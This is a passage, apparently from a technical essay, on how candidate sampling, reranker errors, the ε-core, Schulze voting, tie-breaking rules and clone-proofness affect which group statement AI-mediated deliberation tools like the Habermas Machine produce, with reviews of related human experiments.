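The draft distribution matters as much as the preferences do. If the same 100 people keep their preferences but the model writes X in 90 percent of drafts and Y and Z in 5 percent each, the 40 can no longer block X, because the alternatives they prefer make up only 10 percent of drafts. The 60 can now block Y, whose critical epsilon rises from 0 to 0.5. Chooi and colleagues intend some of this dependence. If a model writes neutral summaries 99 percent of the time and insults a minority in the remaining 1 percent, even a very small minority can block the insult. But they also say the distribution has to be one the participants would broadly accept.

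Changing the temperature therefore alters both the drafts and the standard for judging them. In the limit of greedy decoding, the model gives all the probability to one statement, so that statement's critical epsilon is 0 however much people dislike it. A comparison between temperatures is meaningful only if the evaluator measures critical epsilon against the same reference set of statements each time.

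### How many candidates are enough

Chooi and colleagues prove that a batch of log(1/δ)/ε candidates, where log is the natural logarithm, contains at least one statement in the ε-core with probability at least 1 − δ. For a probability of 95 percent, δ is 0.05 and the logarithm is about 3. Sixteen candidates then give an ε of about 0.19, and an ε of 0.05 requires about 60 candidates.

One person in a group of five is a fifth of the group, so they can block a statement only if they prefer more than 0.80 + ε of the drafts to it.

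| Candidates | ε guaranteed with 95% probability | Share of drafts one person in five must prefer in order to block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | Cannot block |
| 16 | 0.19 | More than 99% |
| 60 | 0.05 | More than 85% |
| 300 | 0.01 | More than 81% |

With 16 candidates, then, the guarantee protects a lone dissenter only from statements that are close to the worst the model would write. With fewer than 15, it gives that person no protection. Two people who agree with each other are better protected, because with 16 candidates they can block any statement if they both prefer the same 79 percent of drafts to it.

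The proof relies on the fact that the ε-core always has a probability of at least ε under the draft distribution. To see this, let each person in turn strike out their least favourite remaining statements until they have removed a probability of (1 − ε)/*n*. This leaves a probability of ε. Suppose a coalition *T* could block a surviving statement with a set *S* of statements that all its members prefer to it. Members strike their least favourites first and the survivor was never struck, so they can't have struck anything in *S*. They therefore struck a probability of at least |*T*|/*n* − ε from outside *S*, which contradicts the fact that the statements outside *S* have a total probability below |*T*|/*n* − ε. Every surviving statement is therefore in the ε-core.

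Each draft misses the ε-core with probability at most 1 − ε, so *N* independent drafts all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which is no more than *e*^(−ε*N*). Setting this last bound equal to δ gives the formula.

Generating an acceptable statement is much easier than identifying it. Chooi and colleagues prove that any method that always works needs on the order of 1/ε² drafts. Their proof uses two statements, each preferred by half the group. If the model writes the first slightly more than 0.5 + ε of the time, the half that prefers it can block the second. If the proportions are reversed, the other half can block the first. To pick correctly, a method has to work out which statement the model writes more often, which is the same problem as finding out which side a slightly biased coin favors. With ε = 0.05, getting that right 95 percent of the time takes about 270 drafts.

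They also give a method that achieves the 1/ε² rate, up to a logarithmic factor. It draws a large batch of statements, picks a random person, removes that person's least favourite statement, and repeats until one is left. The proof shows that, with high probability, the batch and the sampled people are representative enough that any coalition able to block a statement in the full population has a counterpart in the sample. The number of drafts doesn't depend on the size of the population, which is useful for a large consultation. But the constants in the proof are large, so its guarantee requires about 2,700 drafts for an ε of 0.19 and about 48,000 for 0.05.

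Those numbers are for the worst case, and typical cases can be far milder. In the bent-coin example, choosing the wrong statement does little harm, because its critical epsilon is only just above the limit. The 1/ε² result is about telling nearly equal options apart, and a pipeline that fails to do so hasn't necessarily picked a bad statement.

The first bound is tightest when everyone ranks the drafts identically, because the ε-core is then just the top ε of the distribution. Disagreement can make the core larger. Ianovski and Kondratev simulated groups in which each person ranks the candidates at random. With five people and 100 candidates, an average of 21 percent of the candidates were in the core, even at ε = 0. If exactly 21 percent of a model's drafts were in the core, a batch of 16 would have about a 98 percent chance of containing at least one of them. Real opinions are neither random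 nor identical, so neither calculation predicts what a particular group will get. Chooi and colleagues found average critical epsilons below 0.002 in simulations of a veto-based rule choosing from just 20 statements.

### Why more candidates can make the statement worse

With a noiseless reranker, extra candidates never lower the winner's expected score, so the only argument against them is the compute they require. If the reranker makes errors, a statement can score highly either because the group would like it or because the reranker overrates it, so extra candidates can make the winner worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

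Suppose the reranker wrongly predicts that people will welcome C, the compromise on local elections, when they would actually rate it 2 out of 7, against 4 for A and 5 for B. The average true rating of the chosen statement is 4.15 with one candidate and rises to 4.23 with three, then falls to 3.32 with 16 and 2.11 with 64, while the predicted score keeps rising. The reranker puts only 9.5 percent of random pairs of drafts in the wrong order, so it would look fairly good in a test of its accuracy. But those errors all involve C, the type it ranks highest, so it picks C in 56 percent of runs with 16 candidates and 96 percent with 64. The pipeline is most consistent with 64 candidates, where it returns the worst type almost every time, so agreement between reruns is not evidence that the statement is good.

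*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) bounds this kind of damage. Choosing the best of *N* can raise the probability of any output at most *N*-fold, so a set of overrated statements that makes up 1 percent of drafts can win at most 16 percent of runs with 16 candidates. The paper's bound on the loss has two parts. One grows roughly in proportion to *N* times the reranker's rate of pairwise errors. The other shrinks as *N* grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain something good. The paper also proves that, with a well-chosen *N*, picking the top candidate is close to the best any method can do when success means beating a typical draft. The risk from large batches is therefore a reason to choose *N* carefully rather than to avoid selection altogether.

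Khalaf and colleagues observed the rise and fall in experiments with small language models. In one, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between predicted and true quality among the highest-scoring ones. As the number of candidates increased, true quality rose and then fell. In another, they trained small rerankers on preferences from a larger scoring model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. The same pattern appeared in some cases. The larger model stood in for human judgement throughout, so the experiments show that the mechanism works but not where the turning point lies for a real group.

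Their theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as *N* grows seems to need a further condition on the pattern of errors. Suppose 0.1 percent of drafts belong to a fourth type that ranks above C and really is good, while C makes up the other 4.9 percent. The chance of getting a good statement, B or the new type, is 25 percent with one candidate, 61 percent with eight, 10 percent with 100 and nearly 100 percent with 10,000. A developer who sees quality fall after some batch size can't conclude from that alone that it will keep falling. But batches of 10,000 are hardly practical for a live session, so the first peak is probably the one that matters.

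Sriraman and Block also propose a variant whose results don't deteriorate when the batch is large. The software draws *N* candidates, keeps the top 1/*M* of them, and returns one of those at random. With *M* = 4 and a very large batch, C makes up a fifth of the top quarter of drafts in the example, and B makes up the rest. The average true rating is then 4.4, which is better than the plain method achieves with any number of candidates. However, two runs return different types 32 percent of the time, and drawing more candidates will not reduce this. Someone also has to choose *M*. With *M* = 16, the variant returns C in 80 percent of runs and the average rating drops to 2.6, so a sensible choice depends on knowing how often the reranker gives wrong scores to the statements it ranks highest.

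## How voting rules and tie-breaking pick the winner

The formula for the winning type is only approximate for the Habermas Machine, which uses the Schulze method to count both its simulated elections and the participants' vote. Markus Schulze proposed this method in 1997, and more than 200 organisations now use it, including the software project Debian.

### The Schulze method, step by step

Suppose five people rank three statements about speed limits. Statement A keeps the current limits, B lowers them near schools, and C lowers them in all built-up areas.

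| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

The fifth person wants lower limits throughout the town, but would rather change nothing than have a patchwork. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) works through ballots with exactly this pattern.

The first step is to compare the statements in pairs. A beats B 3 to 2, B beats C 4 to 1, and C beats A 3 to 2. A statement wins at this step if it beats both of the others, but none does because the majorities form a cycle.

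Step two is to look for indirect wins. A path is a chain of pairwise comparisons that leads from one statement to another, and it is only as strong as its weakest link. B loses to A directly, but B beats C and C beats A, so there is a path from B to A. Its links are 4–1 and 3–2, which gives it a strength of 3–2. The strongest paths are:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | – | 3–2, direct | 3–2, through B |
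| from B | 3–2, through C | – | 4–1, direct |
| from C | 3–2, direct | 3–2, through A | – |

Step three compares the paths in both directions between each pair of statements. One statement defeats another if its path to the other is stronger than the path back, and any undefeated statement wins. B defeats C because B's path to C has a strength of 4–1, while the path back has a strength of only 3–2. A ties with both B and C. A and B are therefore joint winners, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines whether the group's statement keeps the speed limits or lowers them near schools.

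C can't win here, but its presence causes the tie. Without C in the batch, A beats B by 3 to 2. The temperature, the number of candidates, and anything else that changes which drafts are generated can therefore change the winner by adding or removing a draft that can't win.

### Why small groups tie more often

When five people give strict rankings, no two statements can tie head to head. Two majorities can still be the same size, because five votes can only split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0. With three statements, five ballots can be combined in 7,776 ways. In 540 of these (6.9 percent), the majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the Schulze method always produces a tie. Two statements tie in 180 of those cases, and all three tie in the other 360.

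In a mass election, a cycle would nearly always have one link weaker than the rest, and this difference determines the winner. Schulze proves that, for a fixed number of alternatives, the share of possible ballot combinations without a unique result approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

Near-ties are also more likely in small groups. If everyone chose between two statements by tossing a coin, five people would split 3–2 62.5 percent of the time, and one person on the winning side could then reverse the result by switching. Among 1,001 people, a one-vote margin would occur about 5 percent of the time. An even-numbered group could also tie outright, which would happen 37.5 percent of the time with four people and 2.5 percent of the time with 1,000.

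*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) analysed 2,581 sets of ballots from the Habermas Machine research, in each of which five participants had ranked four statements. Many sets were unanimous or close to it, which makes cycles rarer than in random ballots. But cycles become more likely as the number of candidates grows. With random ballots from five people, the chance that no statement beats all the others rises from 6.9 percent with three statements to 13.9 percent with four, and the machine's simulated elections have sixteen.

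### Rules for breaking the tie

The simplest way to use a random ballot is to draw one of the five ballots and pick whichever of A and B it ranks higher. Three of the five people prefer A to B, so A wins with 60 percent probability.

Schulze's own proposal also uses randomly drawn ballots, but to decide which of two equally strong links counts as stronger. Here the two links are A's win over B and C's win over A, both 3–2. A ballot that ranks A, B, C agrees with only the first win, so A becomes the winner. A ballot that ranks B, C, A agrees with only the second, so B wins. The fifth person's ballot agrees with both, so if the software draws it, it has to draw another. A and B therefore each win half the time.

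Schulze argues that A should not have more than a 50 percent chance of winning. Reversing all five ballots and swapping the names B and C gives back the original ballots, so A must have the same chance of winning on the reversed ballots as on the originals. If that chance were 60 percent, the method would sometimes have to identify A as both the best and the worst statement.

A plain random draw between the joint winners gives the same 50–50 split and is much simpler. But if the operator fixes the seed to make the run repeatable, the draw may pick the same position in the list every time, such as the second joint winner. List order then decides the tie, even though the draw is still labelled "random" in the code.

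The easiest tie-breaking rule to code is to take the first joint winner in the list, and programmers often do this by accident. If drafts A and B tie, the rule picks whichever the software stored first, so the result depends on the order in which the model happened to generate them. Repeating the count on the same batch gives the same winner, which makes the choice look as if the ballots decided it.

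That order may not be neutral either. If the software requests sixteen drafts at once and stores each as it arrives, short drafts will tend to arrive first and win ties. In *Habermolt*, where agents can add statements to a running deliberation, breaking ties by list order would favor statements submitted early.

The highest mean score avoids this dependence, but it needs scores as well as rankings. Suppose the reranker predicts the following agreement on a scale from 1 to 7:

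| | Two people (A, B, C) | Two people (B, C, A) | One person (C, A, B) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 |

B wins the tie-break. If the first two people had rated B 3 instead of 5, and the last person had rated it 1 instead of 4, every ballot would stay the same, but B's mean would fall to 3.8 and A would win. Breaking ties by mean rating brings back the comparison of one person's 6 with another's, which the move to rankings was meant to avoid. In the later vote, participants give only rankings, so breaking a tie this way would let the model's predictions decide between statements that they had left tied.

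| Tie-breaking rule | Result in the example | Same result if repeated on the same batch? | Depends on generation order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random ballot | A 60%, B 40% | Not always | No |
| Schulze's proposal | A 50%, B 50% | Not always | No |
| Random draw | A 50%, B 50% | Not always | It can, with a fixed seed |
| First in the list | Whichever came first | Yes | Yes |
| Highest mean score | B, with the scores in the table above | Yes, if the scores repeat | No, unless the means tie |

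A group could also break ties by critical epsilon, which measures how exposed a statement is to a veto. If the model drafts A, B and C equally often, this favours B, because the two people who rank A last can block it. The pipeline could instead leave the tie unbroken and show the group both winners. Tessler and colleagues mention showing a group several of the top candidates, and this seems more honest when there are joint winners, if people have time to read both.

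A reranker that gives whole-number scores will often rate two drafts equally for the same person. Schulze's method accepts ballots with such ties, but the result can then depend on how the software measures the strength of a win. For example, a 2–0 win with three people indifferent is stronger than a 3–2 win by margin, but weaker by number of supporters. The two measures always rank wins in the same order when ballots have no ties, so a developer could easily choose one without noticing that the choice matters.

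### The same ballots under other rules

Plurality counts only first places. The Borda count gives each statement a point for every statement ranked below it, so with three statements, a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1. Instant-runoff voting removes the statement with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
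| Schulze | – | – | – | A and B tie |
| Plurality | 2 | 2 | 1 | A and B tie |
| Borda count | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| Instant-runoff | 3 in the final | 2 in the final | Eliminated first | A |

The Borda count favors B because only the fifth person ranks it last. Under instant-runoff, that person's ballot transfers from C to A, and A wins. All of these rules are reasonable, and the group has no obvious reason to prefer the one its software uses.

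The Schulze method and ranked pairs both work from pairwise wins, but they can pick different winners. Ranked pairs locks in the wins from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets*, Csar, Lackner and Pichler give a four-candidate example in which each method has a different single winner.

Rules also differ in how much losing statements affect the result. Delemazure tested this on the Habermas Machine ballots and found that removing a losing statement made no difference to the outcome in 95 percent of the sets of ballots under ranked pairs, 90 percent under instant-runoff, 78 percent under Borda and 74 percent under plurality. The test left out the Schulze method, which is the machine's own rule, but Delemazure expects it to behave much like ranked pairs. If so, a case like statement C above is uncommon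 under Schulze, at least with four candidates, and would be much more common under Borda or plurality.

### Why the Habermas Machine uses a clone-proof rule

A language model tends to write the same position many times in slightly different words. In an election, similar options like these can split the vote. When a Canadian city voted on its new name in 1969, Schulze reports 15,870 votes for Thunder Bay, 15,302 for Lakehead and 8,377 for The Lakehead. Thunder Bay won, even though the two Lakehead names together received about 60 percent of the vote.

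The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced the independence of clones criterion in 1987. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) restates his definition of clones as a set of candidates where no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones, or clone-proof, if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, when an outsider wins, which outsider it is. The Schulze method, ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting meet this criterion, but plurality and Borda do not.

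Clones split the vote under plurality, but under Borda a clone can help the original draft win. Say three people prefer keeping the speed limits to lowering them, and two prefer lowering them. With one draft for each position, "keep" wins by 3 points to 2. Now the model writes a second "lower" draft, which all five people rank just below the original. The three people's ballots read keep, lower, second lower, and the other two read lower, second lower, keep. "Keep" has 6 points and the original "lower" draft has 7, so the minority position wins because of a redundant draft that everyone likes less than the original. Under the Schulze method, "keep" still wins because it beats each "lower" draft by 3 to 2.

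According to Chooi and colleagues, the Habermas Machine's developers wanted a clone-proof voting rule. The number of near-copies of a position in a batch depends partly on chance and partly on temperature. Under a clone-proof rule, a position does as well with one draft as with ten, provided the drafts are true clones.

### The dispute over clones

Chooi and colleagues object that one draft shouldn't always have the same chance of winning as ninety-nine similar ones. In their example, 99 drafts are neutral and one insults a minority. If people regard the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them as a single option, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. In a group of five, three votes are enough. Under the veto standard, the minority could block the insult. A model that writes such an insult in 1 percent of drafts would include at least one in 15 percent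 of batches of sixteen, and in 47 percent of sessions with four such batches.

The example is a fair criticism, but the insult wins mainly because of majority rule. Plurality, which isn't clone-proof, would also pick the insult, since three of the five people rank it first. Under a clone-proof rule, adding more neutral drafts also can't count against the insult. An insult is an extreme case. A blunt statement of the majority's view among fifteen conciliatory drafts is more plausible, and it would win for the same reason.

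The disagreement is about whether the number of similar drafts carries information. Chooi and colleagues use the model's distribution to judge which views are mainstream and which are fringe. Clone-proof rules are designed to ignore that number, on the view that it is an accident of sampling. This view has some merit, since the share of drafts expressing each position changes with the temperature, but it leaves the group vulnerable to a single odd draft.

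They also object that the guarantee covers only exact clones, so it no longer applies if even one person ranks another statement between two similar drafts. A five-ballot version of an example in Delemazure's paper shows what can then happen. Drafts K1 and K2 both keep the speed limits, but K2 adds a sentence blaming cyclists for accidents. Draft L lowers the limits.

| People | First | Second | Third |
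|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | K1 | K2 | L |
| 2 | L | K2 | K1 |
| 1 | K1 | L | K2 |

K1 beats both K2 and L by 3 to 2. If the model had not written K1, L would have beaten K2 by 3 to 2, and the group would have endorsed lower limits because of one sentence about cyclists. Delemazure proves that any rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can fail in this way, however few voters separate the near-clones. With four or more candidates, the Schulze method fails even a weaker test, which requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. In Delemazure's counterexample, which needs a larger group, one of the near-clones wins when both are on the ballot, but a statement outside the pair wins if either is removed.

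The Habermas Machine ballots are partial evidence of how much this matters in practice. At least one pair of exact clones appears in 36.5 percent of the ballot sets, compared with 17.3 percent of random sets of the same size. The guarantee covers these pairs, 1,240 in all, but not the 2,751 others that only one person's ballot keeps from being clones.

For those near-misses, ranked pairs still behaved as if the statements were clones in 83 percent of cases, and it passed the weaker test in 96 percent. On the stricter test, Borda scored 71 percent and plurality 73. Chooi and colleagues are therefore right that the guarantee lapses, but most of the protection seems to remain. However, these ballots were on four finalists. A batch of sixteen raw drafts probably contains many more near-copies, so clone-proofness matters most in the simulated election over those drafts.

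### When noise in the scores decides

Everything so far has taken the ballots as given. In the simulated election they come from predicted scores, and those scores contain errors. Suppose a person's true scores for A and B differ by *d*, and the reranker adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to each score. The chance that it puts the two in the right order is

$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

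Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 is there because both scores contain an error. Take σ = 0.1 and give all five people a true gap of the same size, though they may differ on which statement they prefer. A is the true majority choice:

| True gap | One person's order is right | A wins when the true split is 3–2 | A wins when the true split is 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 51% | 55% |
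| 0.05 | 64% | 55% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 62% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Only the ratio of the gap to the noise matters, so a gap of 1 with σ = 1 gives the same row as a gap of 0.1 with σ = 0.1. When the gap is as large as the noise, the reranker predicts the preferences of three people in four correctly, but a 3–2 majority survives in only 62 percent of runs. One wrong ballot on the majority side reverses the result unless an error on the minority side offsets it.

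Noise can also make the majority's choice lose more often than it wins. Suppose three people prefer A by only 0.05 and two prefer B by a full point. The two firm ballots practically never flip, so A wins only if the other three all come out right. Each has a 0.64 chance of doing so, which gives A a 26 percent chance of winning (0.64 cubed). The true majority choice therefore loses about three runs in four, and the errors consistently favour the side with the firmer supporters. Some people would call that an improvement, since B has the higher average score, but it departs from the pipeline's stated rule.

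A reranker's error can change from run to run even if it always gives the same text the same score, because a rerun produces new wordings, and two wordings of the same position may receive slightly different scores. A chatbot that samples its verdicts adds a second source of noise, because it may also judge the same text differently each time.

Averaging repeated scores helps with that second source. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.05, scoring each draft about 22 times would rank the two drafts correctly for one person 95 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.01, it would take more than 500 scorings of each draft, so it is simpler to treat them as tied. Averaging does not remove errors that repeat every time, such as a tendency to overrate long drafts.

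## Experiments with people: does selection change what the group accepts?

A reranker's errors matter to a group only if people notice them in the statements they receive. DeepMind researchers tested this with participants in two projects, published in 2022 and 2024. Both used Chinchilla, which is far behind current models, so the effect sizes are only of historical interest. The designs are still useful because some comparisons change the selection step while keeping the writing model fixed.

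### Sixteen candidates against one

Bakker and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned model with and without candidate selection. In the first version, the model wrote 16 candidates and the reranker picked the one with the highest predicted mean agreement. In the second, the model wrote a single statement, which was shown to the group without reranking. The researchers also tested two prompted versions of Chinchilla, one with worked examples and one without. For each question, participants rated two statements from each of the four versions for agreement and quality on a scale from 1 to 7. The main comparison had 530 people in groups of five. Another had 267 people in groups of four, on topics absent from the training data.

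Selection helped slightly. The researchers averaged each group's agreement ratings for a version's two statements and counted how often each version had the higher average. They describe the advantage of selection as similar to the 59.4 percent win rate that Bakker and colleagues measured for their full pipeline against a copy built on a much smaller model. The selected statements beat those from the prompted versions more than 70 percent of the time, but that figure includes the effect of fine-tuning.

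A regression on the individual ratings separates the two effects:

| Comparison | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 against a single draw, same fine-tuned model | 0.12 (p = 0.011) | 0.26 (p = 0.0002) |
| Single draw from the fine-tuned model against prompting with examples | 0.40 (p < 0.001) | 0.35 (p < 0.001) |

The coefficients are changes in the log-odds of a higher rating. If a typical participant would give a single draw at least "agree" half the time, a coefficient of 0.12 raises that to 53 percent, 0.26 to 56 percent and 0.40 to 60 percent. The difference between 0.12 and 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be chance that selection looks twice as effective on unfamiliar topics.

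The results for unanimity are more favourable to selection. On divisive questions, where group members had started on different sides, everyone agreed with at least one of the two selected statements in 40.8 percent of rounds, compared with 31.9 percent for single draws. That is one extra unanimous group for about every eleven questions. The prompted versions reached 31.6 and 33.8 percent, so fine-tuning raised the average rating without producing more unanimity, and selection seems to have produced nearly all of the gain in unanimity.

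Still, a win rate of about 59 percent is far below the 94 percent that a noiseless reranker could reach by choosing the best of 16 candidates to compare against a single one. If the variation among drafts is normally distributed, a 59 percent win rate implies a correlation of only about 0.13 between the reranker's predicted group score and the group's actual average rating. Either the reranker was poor at telling the drafts apart, or the drafts were so alike that people's ratings of them differed mostly because of noise.

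The selected statements also received more "excellent quality" ratings, so the reranker may have been picking better writing rather than a better fit to the group. For some statements, Bakker and colleagues silently left some members' opinions out of the prompt. The excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on average, with no clear difference in quality ratings. The statements therefore reflected the particular group, but the writing model read the opinions too, so this analysis doesn't show how much of the fit came from the reranker.

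### Why the welfare function made no visible difference

In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the mean, the product or the minimum of the predicted scores, then calculated all three measures from people's real ratings. Statements selected by each measure should have scored best on that measure, but none had the expected advantage. Of the nine comparisons (three pairs of rules, each compared on three measures), only one was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Statements selected by the mean had a higher minimum than statements selected by the minimum. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such fluke 37 percent of the time, so I wouldn't give that result much weight.

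The paper's explanation is that selecting by the mean already helps the least satisfied person, so the three rules lead to similar outcomes. This fits the main experiment, where the selected statements beat single draws on both the group's minimum rating and its mean, but other explanations fit too.

One possible explanation is that the 16 drafts were too similar for the three rules to pick very different statements. The low nucleus cut-off makes this plausible. The drafts can't have been interchangeable, since selected drafts did better than single draws. But if they differed mainly in how well they were written, every rule would tend to pick the same ones.

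A weak reranker would also produce this result. If picking by the predicted mean beats a random draft only 59 percent of the time, two rules that use the same predictions should split close to 50–50. With five people and independent errors of equal size, the predicted minimum is also 1.5 to 2.2 times as noisy as the predicted mean, depending on how far apart the true scores are. Short opinions may contribute to the prediction errors. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had each written their views on abortion and rated five statements. A prompted model predicted the ratings better when it had more of a person's text.

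There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble with the minimum. The reranker learned from pairs of statements that the same person had rated. This training fixes the differences between one person's scores but not their overall level. Suppose the reranker gives these scores:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Person 2, with 3 added to both scores | 4 | 4.5 |

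With the original scores, the mean selects A and the minimum selects B. Adding 3 to both of person 2's scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the model would fit the training data equally well. The mean still selects A, but the minimum now does too, because person 1 is now the lowest scorer. Bakker and colleagues say they assume scores are comparable between people. The minimum and the product need that assumption to pick a winner, but the mean doesn't. A trained network may still give sensible score levels, but this kind of training doesn't correct the levels if they're wrong.

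Knowing how often the three rules picked the same draft would help to decide between these explanations. If they nearly always did, the ratings could hardly have differed. If they picked different drafts and people liked them equally, the reranker is the more likely cause.

### Removing parts of the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues ran three cohorts in 2023, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups and 1,047 rounds of deliberation, partly to test what the reward model and the fine-tuning each contributed. The *Science* article leaves the effect sizes for removing either part to its supplement. The supplement also includes an example session on compulsory voting, in which the group ranked four statements: one from the full machine, one without selection, one without fine-tuning and one without either. The full machine's statement ranked first in the initial vote. In the vote on the revised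 statements, which were all very similar, the one from the fine-tuned model without selection ranked first. One session is too little evidence to compare the versions, but the design is good because each group judges how all four handle its own opinions.

In the supplement, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict people's rankings in two ways. They asked it to rank the candidates, and they measured how probable the model rated each candidate's text when it followed a person's opinion. Both methods did better than chance but worse than the much smaller reward model. The second method is an odd test, since a text can be improbable just because of its wording.

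The best-known results are for the machine as a whole. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and preferred revised statements to initial ones in 64 to 68 percent of final choices. In the three main cohorts, the gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question grew by six to nine percentage points, so groups became less divided. The gap didn't grow in groups that only read each other's opinions.

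Because of those shifts, it matters more which statement a group receives. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the other members' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements shifted more towards the majority, and found no clear relationship (a coefficient of 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07). This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers did not randomly assign the lean of the statements, and a moderate effect would still fit the data.

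### Four statements from the same opinions

The four initial statements that a group ranks come from separate runs of the software, so they are four draws from its outcome distribution. Groups in the virtual citizens' assembly also ranked four revised statements, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the assembly's data. The revised statements all build on the same winning statement and critiques, so they probably vary less than statements from full reruns would.

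Some of the public data are unsuitable for this purpose. When a group ranked statements from different versions of the machine, the statements differ both by chance and because of the settings. The preregistrations for the three main cohorts all have titles about comparing models or evaluating fine-tuning, so an analyst should check which version wrote each statement. In the critique exclusion experiment, some revised statements came from a machine that had not received the critiques. The citizens' assembly looks like the best place to start, since its groups all used the Habermas Machine on the same questions.

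Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how much the four statements differ in content. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses only the participants' opinions, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies how to select among those opinions. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) replaced people's critiques with simulated ones and generated new revised statements, but a model scored the results. Delemazure's work on clones came closest, though it covers rankings rather than texts. Exact clones were about twice as common in those rankings as in random ballots, as one would expect if separate runs often repeat a position.

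The simplest analysis would sort the statements by position and compare them in pairs. Four statements make six pairs, and the share of pairs that differ estimates the chance that two runs differ. For a single group, this estimate is very rough. A pipeline that returns "keep" 90 percent of the time and "lower" 10 percent will produce four matching statements in 66 percent of rounds, and one with a 70–30 split will do so in 25 percent. Averaging over groups gives a much more accurate estimate. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* kept 174 rounds from the assembly. With that many rounds, the average would be accurate to about four percentage points either way if every round had a 70–30 split.

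Another analysis could use a measure that Tessler and colleagues built, which places each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree" by its similarity in meaning to each answer. On this measure, the initial group statements gave minority opinions an average weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. The average of 0.29 could mean that minority opinions get proportionate weight in every run, or that they get none in one run and too much in the next. The spread of the four scores within each round would show which is closer to the truth.

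### Equal approval with different content

No human study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied only the number of candidates or the reranker. The closest studies vary the model. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had five models summarise sets of opinions three times each. Each of the 750 summaries received ratings from six people who had not contributed opinions. If individual ratings vary by about one point on the five-point scale, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.6, which is too large to support a conclusion about any one pair of summaries. Ratings across all 250 sets of three could still show whether people like some reruns more than others.

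Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied AI facilitators in live chats rather than systems that write a group statement. Groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities. One study, with 204 participants, compared three models, and another, with 675, compared two styles of facilitation against no facilitator. Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus in either study, but in exploratory analyses it shifted the share for some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. A measure of agreement can't detect a shift like that, because three people who all give a charity 50 percent agree as much as three who all give it 40. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitators influenced the outcome.

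The same thing can happen with written statements. In an example from Bakker and colleagues, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only the third person wanted a ban.

| Version | Position of the statement | Agreement ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 | No ban at home, but a ban in public places | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned, single draw | Ban at home if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 |
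| Prompted with examples | Ban at home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 |
| Prompted without examples | No ban at home | 3, 3, 5, 3 | 3.5 |

The two prompted versions took opposite positions but received the same average rating. The fine-tuned model also returned different policies with and without selection, although another single draw might have opposed the ban too. Ratings may not reflect other aspects of the content either. In an example on subsidising house prices, the selected statement opens with a new sentence, then repeats one participant's paragraph almost word for word.

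No group in these experiments went through the whole process twice, and people who have already read and criticised one statement can't start again from the same opinions. A larger consultation could avoid this problem by running the software twice on the same opinions, randomly assigning half the participants to each statement, and comparing what the two halves accept and how their views change.

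## Simulations and tests run on language models

Some researchers have language models play the voters, the judges or both. Unlike real participants, simulated ones can start again from the same opinions, so researchers can repeat a procedure dozens of times and change one part of it. However, the models may behave differently from the people they replace.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used data from 100 human groups that had discussed a Wason task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule, and gave each participant's initial answer to a model agent. The agent groups ended in full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents nearly always did, but the gap was the same size when Shao matched the groups on participation. The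 synthetic voters described next rank statements alone, without discussion, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but simulated groups may still look easier to please than real ones.

### Voting rules and synthetic voters

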